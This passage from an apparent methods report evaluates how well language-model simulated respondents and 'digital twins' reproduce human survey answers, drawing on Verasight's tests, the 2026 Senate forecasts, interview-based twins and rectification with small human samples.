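The third report covered brand awareness and product tests, where the errors were much larger than in politics. For the fourth, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. Verasight put these to 2,000 adults and, using GPT-5.2, to a persona of each adult. Across 52 single-answer questions, the average error was 14.5 points per answer option. The questions had about six options each, so this is a total variation distance of about 42 points. The average error was smallest for politics, at 12.1 points per option, and largest for health care, at 23.4.

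| Question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Acceptability of restricting Black Lives Matter protests | 2.5 |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 |
| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| Whether customer service is getting better or worse | 27 |
| Whether workers who understand AI are safer in their jobs | 29 |
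| Own experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Whether employers respect online degrees | 33 |

The theme park does not exist, and probably no pollster had asked about it before. The simulation still did well because the personas included people's party and their 2024 vote, which largely determine whether someone would want to go. Questions about bad medical care are harder, even though plenty has been written on the subject, because a person's age, education and party hardly indicate whether that person has received any. Morris and Leff conclude that for a simulation to work, the model must have learned how groups differ on the subject, and opinion on it must follow the traits in the persona.

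The simulation did so badly on questions where people could tick several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of these averages. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people ticked. Doudkin found the same fault on this kind of question.

### The strongest version

By mid-2026, Verasight's researchers were trying to build the best simulation they could. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe a system they named THESEUS, which works in four steps:

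1. It draws 1,000 adult citizens from the individual records of the American Community Survey.
2. It adds a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of the person's own finances and a main news source, using statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews.
3. GPT-5.4 reasons about each persona and gives a probability for every option on 16 questions.
4. Raking matches the personas to census totals and to the political totals in the interviews.

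The average error fell to 6.6 points per option. Morris and colleagues say the worst question was about seven times as bad as the best. The total variation distance, calculated from their figures, is about twelve times as large for the worst question:

| Question | Options | Average error per option | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting intention for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Trump's approval rating | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
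| US military operations in Iran | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Pardons for the January 6 rioters | 3 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Making Washington, DC a state | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
| Voting for a new party | 5 | 10.1 | 25 |
| How much people had heard about US strikes in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32 |

On the first two questions, THESEUS was nearly as accurate as a second real poll of 1,000 people would have been. This was partly because its personas' political mix was based on the party and past vote of the same 15,000 people whose pooled answers were the benchmark. Once that mix is right, voting intention is nearly right as well.

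Morris and colleagues explain the pattern by saying the method works where stable party loyalty decides the answer. That fits the questions on Iran and the pardons, which concern recent events but divide people by party. It fits deportation less well, since that question also divides people by party and pollsters ask about it constantly. Their explanation is probably broadly right, but a user could not have used it to predict which answers to trust.

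Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude did not help either, and putting current news into the prompts made most answers worse, because every persona's answers moved towards the national mood that the news described. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

The errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the simulation pulled each party towards an even split. Verasight's first report, which had each persona give a single answer, instead exaggerated the gaps between parties. Averaging probabilities tends to make groups look moderate, and step 2 of THESEUS is a second likely cause. A separate model assigned each political trait from the person's demographics, so personas could be both Democrats and Trump voters more often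 than real people are.

The 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's own panel. A company that already has them can reuse them for many simulated surveys, but a company without them would first have to spend as much as several ordinary polls cost.

### Simulated people who always have an opinion

Models have gaps in their knowledge, but simulated respondents also know too much. A model trained on thousands of pages about zoning gives an opinion even when it is simulating a man who left school at 16 and never follows the news. Nobody in Morris's simulation chose "don't know" on zoning, although 29% of real people did. The results still differ when those people are left out. Among real respondents with an opinion, 39% (28 of every 71) wanted to limit zoning rules, compared with 59% of simulated ones.

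THESEUS set the frequency of "don't know" answers in the prompt, telling the model to expect them from 2–5% of people on famous questions and from 18–35% on obscure ones. This makes the output look more realistic, but the share of "don't know" answers is largely Verasight's own estimate. A campaign that wanted to find out how many voters had no view on DC statehood would have received that estimate.

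The Venezuela question shows why the fault is hard to fix. Its wording explained that US forces had carried out airstrikes and captured President Nicolás Maduro, so the model did not need to have read about the event. But it still had to judge how many people had paid attention, and text about an event is written by people who did. Smith found a related problem in Pew's digital twins, which made some answers look nearly universal.

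A short quiz can show whether simulated respondents know more than the people they represent. If 90% of simulated adults without a degree can name the head of the central bank but only 30% of real ones can, the simulation will probably also overstate how many people recognise a new brand, understand a ballot measure or have heard of a government scheme. The human figures are often already available because many surveys include factual questions.

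### The 2026 midterms

Elections test all of this unusually well, because the model answers before the result exists and officials later count the votes. In Verasight's sixth report, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the same three researchers describe such an out-of-sample test on 14 competitive US Senate races. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million kinds of voter, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave a probability for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with that day's polling averages.

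Their main measure is the root-mean-square error of the margin, which is the Democrat's lead over the Republican among votes for those two.

| | Silicon sample | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average tilt towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error that remains without the tilt | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row is the error left after subtracting the squared tilt, √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0. About half of the simulation's squared error came from a tilt towards Republicans across the states, and without it the two methods were less than a point apart. With only fourteen races, a difference of one winner means nothing. The test supports the modest claim that the silicon sample did somewhat worse than polls in a year when polls did badly.

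Verasight scored the simulation and the polls on the votes counted by 5 November, but counting in the United States goes on for weeks. The Democratic lead in the national House vote grew from 13.5 points on 10 November (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026) to 14.2 by 2 December (Political Wire, *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing*, 2026). If the Senate margins also moved by a point towards Democrats in every state, the errors would rise to about 9.0 for the simulation and 7.0 for the polls, and the gap between them would stay the same.

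The tilt mattered because so many races were close. Democrats won all six states that forecasters had rated as toss-ups, according to the count of 24 November used in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026). They won Alaska, Iowa, Kansas and Ohio by between 4 and 5.5 points, so a lean of 5.7 points was enough to reverse any of those results. Stevenson also found that the final *New York Times* and Siena polls missed the six margins by 2.1 points on average, while Emerson's, which covered only four of the states, missed by 7.15. Those polls were taken in the last weeks of the campaign, when the Verasight forecast was already a month old.

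The simulation got the direction of most differences between groups right but made the differences too small. Its results had a correlation of 0.79 with The Voter Poll, a large survey of voters. It was least accurate for young people, independents who lean towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024, because their party and past vote are little help in predicting their answers. Verasight also supplies data to The Voter Poll, so this benchmark, unlike the vote count, is partly its own product.

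Much of the tilt may have come from the choice of population. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Trump won in 2024 by 1.5 points, but the people who voted in 2026 had favoured Kamala Harris in 2024 by about 5, because his voters stayed home more often. Personas that reproduce the 2024 electorate would start out 6 or 7 points too Republican for 2026 unless their designers allowed for turnout.

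Morris attributes the polls' error, about 5 points nationally, mainly to turnout as well. Respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, but pollsters then applied turnout models that reduced their weight. Morris could work this out after the election because the interviews were on file. When a silicon sample is wrong, only the model's guesses are available, and they can't be used to diagnose the error in this way.

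An academic forecast of the same midterms erred in the other direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their personas invented biographies, memories of major events and, for some, exposure to the news. They then took each persona through the stages of thought that survey researchers believe people go through when they answer. They estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points in the House vote, 4.5 points more than in the count of 2 December. Jonaitis and colleagues treated the gap between their estimate and the polling average of 8.7 points as a sign of left-wing bias, but the polling average was 5.5 points too low.

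One number from a single weekly wave, with what the researchers call substantial uncertainty, cannot establish that the method beats polls. This silicon sample and Verasight's leaned in opposite directions in the same election, one by 5.7 points towards Republicans and the other by 4.5 towards Democrats, so nobody could have corrected either by subtracting a known bias.

### Other countries

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) tested models on Chile, which English-language text covers thinly. It used a face-to-face survey of 1,482 Chileans that the Centro de Estudios Públicos ran in August and September 2024. The personas contained demographic traits, with and without political interest and ideology. The study reports excellent performance on questions about trust in institutions, with scores above 0.90.

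The best scores were for trust in political parties, but GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick almost certainly got them by giving the most common answer for all 1,482 people. All three had an accuracy of 0.940, a precision of 0.883, a recall of 0.940 and an F1-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.911. If a share p of people give the most common answer and a model gives that answer for everyone, its accuracy and recall are p, its precision, weighted by the frequency of each answer, is p², and its F1-score is 2p²/(1 + p). With p = 0.94, these come to 0.940, 0.884 and 0.911.

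The same holds for trust in Congress, where both GPT models scored 0.893. Llama and Qwen gave more varied answers to that question and matched fewer people, at 82% and 78%. The models correctly reproduced Chileans' general distrust of their parties and Congress, but showed no ability to tell one Chilean from another.

The 13 models correctly predicted how between 44% and 55% of individual Chileans rated the national economy. Several models scored close to 54% but had low F1-scores, which suggests they gave nearly everyone the same answer. About 54% of Chileans therefore probably gave the most common answer, which would put the best model only about one percentage point above always guessing that answer.

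*Evaluating Silicon Sampling* (Ma, 2025) used answers given by 6,076 people from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about how far they accept facial recognition technology. Ma had three models answer on a five-point scale and measured their agreement with the human answers using a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

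| Information in the persona | Agreement (kappa) | Average error, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0.90 to 1.73 |
| Experience and views of the technology | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.75 to 1.12 |
| Both | 0.37 to 0.45 | 0.79 to 0.95 |

Demographics were almost useless for predicting this attitude in Ma's study. However, Ma's list of traits does not include the country, and the example persona names none, so the model could not distinguish a Chinese woman from a German woman of the same age, income and education. Ma also reports only pooled results. The study is therefore good evidence that the six demographic facts barely predict this attitude, but weak evidence about what models know of each country. The facts that raised the agreement came from the same survey, and some are close to the question itself, such as whether the person considers the technology useful.

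The Eurobarometer test is more informative about countries because its personas named them. The best models reproduced the differences between EU members fairly well. Ziaei's results for Nigeria and Kenya suggest that models would not do as well on countries that appear less in the training text. Testers should report each country separately and compare the scores with a baseline that assigns every country the all-country average.

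### Telling memory from skill

A simulation can also match an old survey because the results were in the model's training data, a problem that researchers call contamination. Morris's first report mentions a 2024 article in which a language model reproduced the state results of the 2020 presidential election with a correlation above 0.9. Those results had been public for four years. State results change little from one election to the next, so copying the 2016 results would also have given a correlation above 0.9.

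The most direct check is to ask unpublished questions. Verasight did this with questions that other researchers sent in, and for its latest test it also simulated answers to the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, which had not yet come out. A tester without a budget for interviews can calculate figures for narrow groups from a survey's raw data, as Doudkin did.

Comparing published and unpublished questions is misleading unless they are of the same kind. Suppose the error is 4 points on ten published questions and 10 points on ten unpublished ones. The model may be remembering published results, but if the published questions are about Trump and the unpublished ones about shopping, the whole gap could arise because party loyalty makes the Trump answers easier to predict. Comparing errors separately for questions that divide the parties and questions that don't removes most of this confusion.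 The theme park question suggests that party loyalty can make answers much easier to predict even when the model has no published result to remember.

A second check uses results from after the model's training. The cutoff is the end of the training data, not the model's release, which can be many months later. A model with web access has no cutoff. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) showed the effect of outside information informally, two weeks before the election. All ten chatbots said that Democrats would win the Senate, which they did, when they could read polls and betting markets. Without that information, six said that Republicans would keep it. One variant of THESEUS had the same weakness. A model did "deep research" on each question and the program moved the personas halfway towards the model's estimate, so any poll found in that research became part of the simulation.

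Anyone running such a test should register both the plan and the simulated answers before the human results appear. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, takes this prospective approach. It cites a benchmark in which teams predict the results of a very large experiment before the organisers reveal them.

Even a result from after training may be easy to predict, because most opinions change slowly, so the baseline is the last published figure. Suppose 40% supported a policy in the last survey the model could have been trained on, and 46% support it now. A simulation that gives 44% is off by 2 points, while the old figure is off by 6, so the simulation anticipated most of the change. A simulation that gives 40% does no better than the old figure. If opinion had moved by only a point, a simulation that anticipated the change and one that repeated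 the old figure would both look accurate.

The third check is to reword a familiar question so that people's answers should change. One of the THESEUS questions asks about raising taxes on companies and on families earning more than $400,000. A tester could lower the threshold to $100,000, which would affect many more families, and put each version to half of a small human sample. If human support falls from 62% to 40% while simulated support goes from 61% to 59%, the model is probably repeating training text about the familiar version. A tester can also change a few words without changing the meaning. People's answers should then stay about the same, and if the simulated answers jump, the model was relying on the exact wording.

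## Collecting new data from real people

When a model has too little information about a question or a group, researchers can collect more from real people and put it in the prompt. They build digital twins from long interviews, surveys with hundreds of questions, or the past answers of people in a long-running panel.

This material is expensive, and whoever collects it could simply ask the same people the question of interest. A twin is therefore useful only if it does well on questions its human counterpart has not been asked.

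### Interviews conducted by an AI

The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which Park, Zou and colleagues first released in 2024 and have since revised with newer models. A recruitment firm found 1,052 US adults, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer that followed a script from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of life in the United States. To avoid favouring the survey questions they planned to predict, the team used a script written by outsiders. It first asks for the person's life story, then covers family, work, money, health, religion, race and politics.

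The interviewer combines several programs:

1. A speech program reads a scripted question aloud.
2. Another program transcribes the reply.
3. GPT-4o reads its notes on the person and the latest part of the conversation, then either writes a follow-up question or moves on.
4. A time limit on each scripted question keeps the whole interview to about two hours.

If someone says they grew up in New Hampshire and enjoyed nature there, the program might ask about their favourite trails. If someone says "I am a dentist" when asked about their job, it moves on to the next question. On average, it added 82 follow-ups to the 99 scripted questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words.

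Park and colleagues compared the program with human interviewers in a pilot of 35 interviews, 10 of them conducted by humans. Twins built from the two kinds of transcript predicted survey answers equally well, which is encouraging, but a pilot this small could have detected only a large difference.

After the interview, the participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. They received $60 for the first stage and $30 for the second. The recruitment firm counted 1,458 people who finished the first stage and 1,052 who came back, so these payments alone came to about $119,000.

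### Keeping the answers out of the prompt

To build a twin, the team pastes the whole transcript into the prompt and tells the model to "answer each survey question exactly as this person would". The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, which gets up to four survey questions at a time and has to choose from the listed options. Other versions of the twin receive the person's other survey answers, those answers plus the transcript, a short paragraph the person wrote about themselves, or five demographic facts.

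A test like this is uninformative if the prompt already contains the answer. The interview and the General Social Survey, for example, include nearly identical questions about which party people identify with. Park and colleagues therefore paired every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all. They had a language model flag near-duplicates, checked the flagged pairs by hand, and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions. Keeping those questions would have raised the interview twins' score from 69.4% to 72.4%.

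Closely related questions are harder to remove. For example, when a twin built from survey answers predicts someone's view of sex before marriage, its prompt may include that person's view of sex among 14- to 16-year-olds. Park and colleagues also describe a stricter test that removes the whole block of related questions. For the personality questionnaire, they always removed every answer about the trait being tested.

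A buyer should ask how the seller chose the held-out questions. If only the question being tested is removed from the twin's data, the test measures how well the twin fills gaps in a survey the person has mostly completed. Removing every question on the same topic comes closer to measuring how the twin would do on a new survey.

### How much the interviews added

The table shows how often each kind of twin matched its person's exact answer on the remaining 150 questions. The last column rescales each score so that 0% is the score from always giving the most common answer and 100% is people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

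| Information about the person | Exact matches | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics and a paragraph in the person's own words were almost useless here. The interview and the survey answers each got the simulation halfway to matching real people's answers. Using both worked better than using either alone, so they contained partly different information.

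People usually quote this study's normalised accuracy as 0.83 with interviews, 0.86 with interviews plus survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics alone. The latest revision keeps the first two figures as the results for GPT-4o but lowers the demographics figure to 0.71. Always guessing the most common answer would score about 0.75, so GPT-4o with demographics alone did worse than a method that uses no information about the person. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.88, 0.92 and 0.77, five or six points higher than GPT-4o in each case. The gain from interviews over demographics alone was similar for both models, at 12 points with GPT-4o and 11 with Claude Opus 5.5.

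Some of the gain comes from testing twins on answers people gave the same day as the answers used to build them. When Park and colleagues compared the same twins with the answers people gave two weeks later, scores for twins with both kinds of data fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while scores for those with only demographics stayed at about 60%.

The interview helps most with facts. A language model read 200 of the transcripts and judged that they stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and stated or implied it for four in ten. They stated or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but to only about 25% of those about political and moral attitudes. Accordingly, the interview twins did better than the survey twins on work, religion, class and well-being, but worse on attitudes. The interview twins beat the demographic twins by 5 points even on questions whose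 answers the transcripts neither stated nor implied.

The extra data also reduced the faults that come from relying on a few traits. The spread of the twins' answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. The average strength of the correlation between two answers fell from 0.36 to 0.21, but the twins were still too consistent, since the figure for people was 0.12. In the five experiments, the median effect fell from 8.2 to 4.9 times the human effect. A study planned around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only one twenty-fourth of the people it needs.

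The interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, where players decided, for example, how much of $5 to share with a stranger. The twins' predictions were off by 27% of the scale with demographics and 29% with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone was off by 28%. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 21%. No one said in their interview how they would play, and only about one case in eighteen contained any basis for a guess.

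Three members of the team, including Park, later founded Simile, which works with Gallup on simulated respondents. They state that the team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and 22 colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, ran a harder test. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans who had answered about 500 questions over four sessions totaling 145 minutes. The questions covered personality (279 of them), mental ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biased thinking, shopping choices and 14 demographic facts.

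In 2025 the team invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms and online privacy to luxury goods and misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance and gave GPT-4.1 each person's complete record (about 128,000 characters) along with the new questions.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
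|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.002, which chance could explain. It raised the correlation by about a third, to 0.197, but that still accounts for only 4% of the differences between people.

One measure can improve without the other because a twin can rank people correctly without matching their answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. The model might answer 3 for both when given only demographics, and 3 and 5 when given the full record. Every answer is one point off, but with the full record the model ranks the two people correctly.

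For the average answer of the whole group, the twins missed by 0.352 standard deviations on average. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that would be about 18 percentage points. Peng and colleagues translated this into a number of people. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, the average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The sample that is as accurate as the twins therefore satisfies

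1/n = 0.352² = 0.124, so n ≈ 8,

which Peng and colleagues round to about ten people. Even eight is generous, because they squared the average miss when they should have averaged the squared misses, and that always gives a number at least as large. If the misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the twin panel is worth about five people.

The same rule gives about 10 people for the demographic twins in Park and colleagues' survey questions, whose averages were 0.31 standard deviations off. It gives about 39 for the twins with interviews and survey answers, whose averages were 0.16 off.

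Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five distortions:

| Distortion | What they found | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes | Compare the spread of the answers |
| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of demographic personas than to their own person's | Measure both distances |
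| Unequal accuracy | Twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views | Compare accuracy across groups |
| Ideological bias | Twins trusted people more and were more at ease with technology, such as hiring algorithms | See whether errors on different topics lean the same way |
| Too much rationality | Twins knew nearly every fact and did well on tests of reasoning | Ask new questions that have correct answers |

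The last distortion has an exception that matters when checking a product against famous experiments. People tend to stay with a preselected option. The twins did not show this default effect in a newly designed experiment, but they showed it strongly in a classic one that was probably described in the model's training data.

The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but none did clearly better than GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, which reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. More capable models have come out since, and their scores on this test are unknown.

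### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One team reports a score of 0.92 and the other finds almost no gain over demographics. Part of the conflict comes from scoring, because normalised accuracy starts high for any method. Twin-2K-500 had reported 88% for its twins. But scoring does not explain all of the conflict, because Park and colleagues' best twins covered two thirds of the distance from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to people's own consistency.

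The studies also compute correlations differently. Park and colleagues correlate each person's answers with their twin's across questions, while Peng and colleagues correlate people's answers with their twins' on one question at a time. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 6, 4 and 2. Ann answers 7, 4 and 2, Ben answers 5, 4 and 2, and both their twins answer 6, 4 and 2. Across questions, the correlation is 0.99 for Ann and 0.98 for Ben, because the twins match the average answers, which are high for the first question and low for the last. Across people, the twins don't help to predict how Ann and Ben differ, because they give the same answers for both.

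In Park and colleagues' personality results, simulations using demographics alone had a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as giving everyone the average score. Anyone who wants to know which customers would buy a product needs the correlation across people.

The most important difference is how close the new questions were to the material in the prompt. Park and colleagues predicted answers to one survey from an interview on similar subjects and from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues predicted reactions to new articles, products and job offers from personality tests and puzzles. To find out whether the errors came from the language model or the records, they trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, along with those people's full records. The correlation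 between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. The records contained little information about these outcomes, and the twins had used a good part of it.

The conventional model needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. One advantage of the twins is that they needed none of these answers.

### Using answers people have already given

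Many organisations already hold years of answers from the same people. *Synthetic Personalities*, by Kinzinger and Hartmann, tests how well twins built from such data match real people. It uses the German Socio-Economic Panel to build twins of 500 participants and tests them on 183 held-out questions from the panel. The best twins had an accuracy of 0.788, on the same measure as Peng and colleagues used, and a correlation across people of 0.59, three times the Columbia figure. Both studies calculate this correlation one question at a time, so much of the difference is probably due to how similar the test questions were to those used to build the twins.

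Kinzinger and Hartmann also varied the amount of information. They ranked the panel's questions by how varied people's answers were and added them in stages. The gains shrank after three quarters of the material. When they used all of it, the raw questions and answers worked better than a written summary of the person for all three models they tried. Letting the model reason before it answered improved the ranking of people but not the accuracy.

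A Dutch test put more distance between the old answers and the new ones. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, by Jia and colleagues, uses the LISS panel, which recruits Dutch households at random. Each prompt contained 34 background facts, a summary of the person's answers from before 2023, and the past answers that a search program found most closely related to the new question. The twins had to predict answers from 2023 onwards. In the main test, the old answers came from one-off surveys and the new ones from the panel's regular questionnaires, on subjects such as health, work and politics.

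GPT-5.4's answers exactly matched the real person's 47.8% of the time with no information about the person, 50.7% with the background facts, 52.1% with the summary and 53.1% with the related answers. The person's history added at most 2.4 points over the background facts. It improved the overall distribution of answers more, reducing its distance from the human distribution by 18%.

Jia and colleagues found that the distributions of the twins' answers matched those of real people most closely on family, politics, values and religion, and least closely on leisure, social life and personality. Accuracy was highest on questions where most people give the same answer, and lowest for unusual people and on questions that divide opinion. The twins also failed to reproduce the groups of like-minded respondents that appear in the real data, so a company could not use them to sort its customers into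 types.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gain when the old and new questions were close. The study used SHARE, a European survey of people aged 50 and over, to simulate 5,461 participants in France, Germany and Spain. One set of personas contained seven demographic facts. The other added about 175 of the person's own answers, leaving out only the question under test. The table gives the total variation distance between the simulated and real answers, in points.

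| Question | Demographics | With 175 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Needs help reading medical instructions | 64 | 15 |
| Own health | 51 | 13 |
| Can make ends meet | 46 | 26 |
| Interest earned on €2,000 over two years | 58 | 37 |
| Sad or depressed in the last month | 29 | 31 |
| Change in own memory | 25 | 28 |
| Satisfaction with life | 25 | 25 |
| Average of 15 questions | 42 | 28 |

The gains were largest where the survey asks about the same thing in several ways. For example, the prompt included how often the person felt full of energy, which is closely related to health. Garzón and colleagues acknowledge that leaving in related questions may have helped. Even so, an average distance of 28 points is large, and a conventional model trained on other people's answers to the same question matched individuals better on 11 of the 15 questions.

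On the interest question, nearly all the demographic personas gave the correct answer, €2,420. The personas with 175 answers made a few more of the usual mistakes, such as forgetting the interest on the interest, but still far fewer than people do. They also did not reproduce the "don't know" answers that some people gave.

The same team, most of whom work for the insurer AXA, also tried to replicate an American study of what makes people save for retirement. They conclude that only the personas with detailed answers reproduced how the study's three psychological factors combine, but this overstates the match. The original study found a positive effect (0.13) for the combination of risk tolerance and thinking about the future, while the personas produced a negative one (−0.09).

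The SHARE data also had privacy terms that ruled out cloud services, so the researchers had to run a small open model on their own machines. Anyone planning to build twins should check what participants have agreed to before choosing a model.

*InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulations from existing public interviews and tests them on answers left out of the prompt, so it needs no new data. This works only for people who have given public interviews, and they are unlikely to resemble a company's customers or a country's voters.

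### What to collect

Taken together, the tests suggest that closeness to the question matters more than the amount of data:

| Test | Information | Questions predicted | Result with demographics | Result with the added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Interview and survey answers | Same survey | 60.4% exact matches | 72.8% |
| Garzón and colleagues | About 175 answers | Same survey | 42 points from the real distribution | 28 points |
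| Jia and colleagues | Years of past answers | Later surveys, mostly other topics | 50.7% exact matches | 53.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | About 500 answers | New studies | Accuracy 0.746 | 0.748 |

The tests use different measures, but two of them count exact matches, and their gains were 12.4 and 2.4 points. Ma's four-country study of facial recognition had a similar result. People's experience and views of the technology predicted their acceptance of it, while demographics did not. A team that wants to simulate attitudes to electric cars should therefore ask people about driving, fuel costs, home charging and the environment before asking for their life stories. General biography is worth collecting when the future questions are unknown or concern people's circumstances more than their opinions.

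Twins often do about as well with less material on each person. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, the twins still matched 67.1% of answers, compared with 69.4% for the full interview. Bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%, so most of the benefit comes from what people said rather than how they said it. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record did equally well. It included each person's test scores and their rank among other participants, which may explain why it lost so little, while the written portraits in the German test did worse than the raw answers. For a fixed budget, 25-minute interviews with more people will usually be better than two-hour interviews with a few.

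### Whom to interview

People who agree to long interviews tend not to match the population. In Park and colleagues' sample, only 24 people (2.3%) had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. That is too few to show whether the method works for this group. Democrats made up 35% of the sample, against a target of 27%. Weighting can adjust these shares, but each of the 24 would then count as more than four people.

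Those hard-to-reach groups also stand to gain most from better data. With demographics alone, twins were 6.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted education group than for the worst-predicted one. With interviews and survey answers, the gap was 2.7 points, slightly less than the 3.5-point gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points. A project that can afford only a few hundred interviews should interview more people from the groups the model is likely to predict poorly, then weight the groups back to their true shares.

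Interviews also create obligations that a table of census traits does not, because a two-hour life story can identify the person who told it even after a program has replaced the names. Park and colleagues warned participants of this risk, gave them 25 years to withdraw their data, and have not released the transcripts.

### When detail adds nothing

A small pilot can show whether the planned data will help:

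1. Ask about 200 people from the target group the background questions you plan to collect, plus a few questions like the ones you want to predict.
2. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts the second set from demographics alone, always testing it on people it has not seen.
3. Fit it again with all the background data.
4. Build twins of the same people and score them on the same questions.

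If neither the second statistical model nor the twins beat demographics, the background data probably contain little information about the subject, and a longer interview of the same kind is unlikely to change that. The economic games are an example. If the statistical model beats demographics but the twins do not, the language model isn't using information that the data contain, so a different prompt or model may help.

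The pilot also produces 200 real answers to the questions of interest. These estimate a population average much more accurately than a twin panel that is only as accurate as a sample of 10 or even 39 people. At Pew's $11 per respondent, surveying 39 people would cost about $430, while 1,052 interviews at $60 each cost about $63,000. A twin panel used only to estimate averages would therefore have to replace nearly 150 surveys to recover the cost of the interviews. A twin panel makes more sense when a team has many questions about the same people, needs to know who differs from whom, or already owns the data. A team can also use a fresh sample of a few hundred people to measure the simulation's error and subtract it, a method called rectification.

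## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Suppose a team wants to know how many adults support a policy. It builds 5,000 personas from census records, and 62% of them say yes. It then asks 200 randomly chosen real people the same question, builds a persona for each of them in the same way, and simulates their answers. For these 200 people, 60% of the simulated answers are yes, but only 51% of the real ones are. The simulation was 9 points too high for this sample, so the team subtracts 9 points from the original 62% and reports 53%.

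With N simulated respondents, n real people, y for a real answer and ŷ for a simulated one, the rectified estimate is

(1/N) Σ ŷ + (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ) = 0.62 + (0.51 − 0.60) = 0.53.

The first sum covers the 5,000 simulated respondents and the second covers the 200 real people. The result is right on average no matter how bad the simulation is, because any constant error appears in both sums and cancels. A simulation that was 30 points too high would give the same 53%.

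The same numbers in a different order show what the simulation contributes:

0.51 + (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.53.

This is the human result plus an adjustment of 2 points. The simulated answers were slightly less favourable among the 200 than among the 5,000, which suggests that the 200 people happen to lean a little more towards "no" than the public does. The adjustment compensates for that, but it helps only if the simulated answers help predict who is likely to say yes or no.

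Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. It combines a few reliable measurements with many predictions from any model. Hullman and colleagues describe a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, which gives the same formula for estimating an average when the human sample is a simple random sample.

### How much weight the simulation deserves

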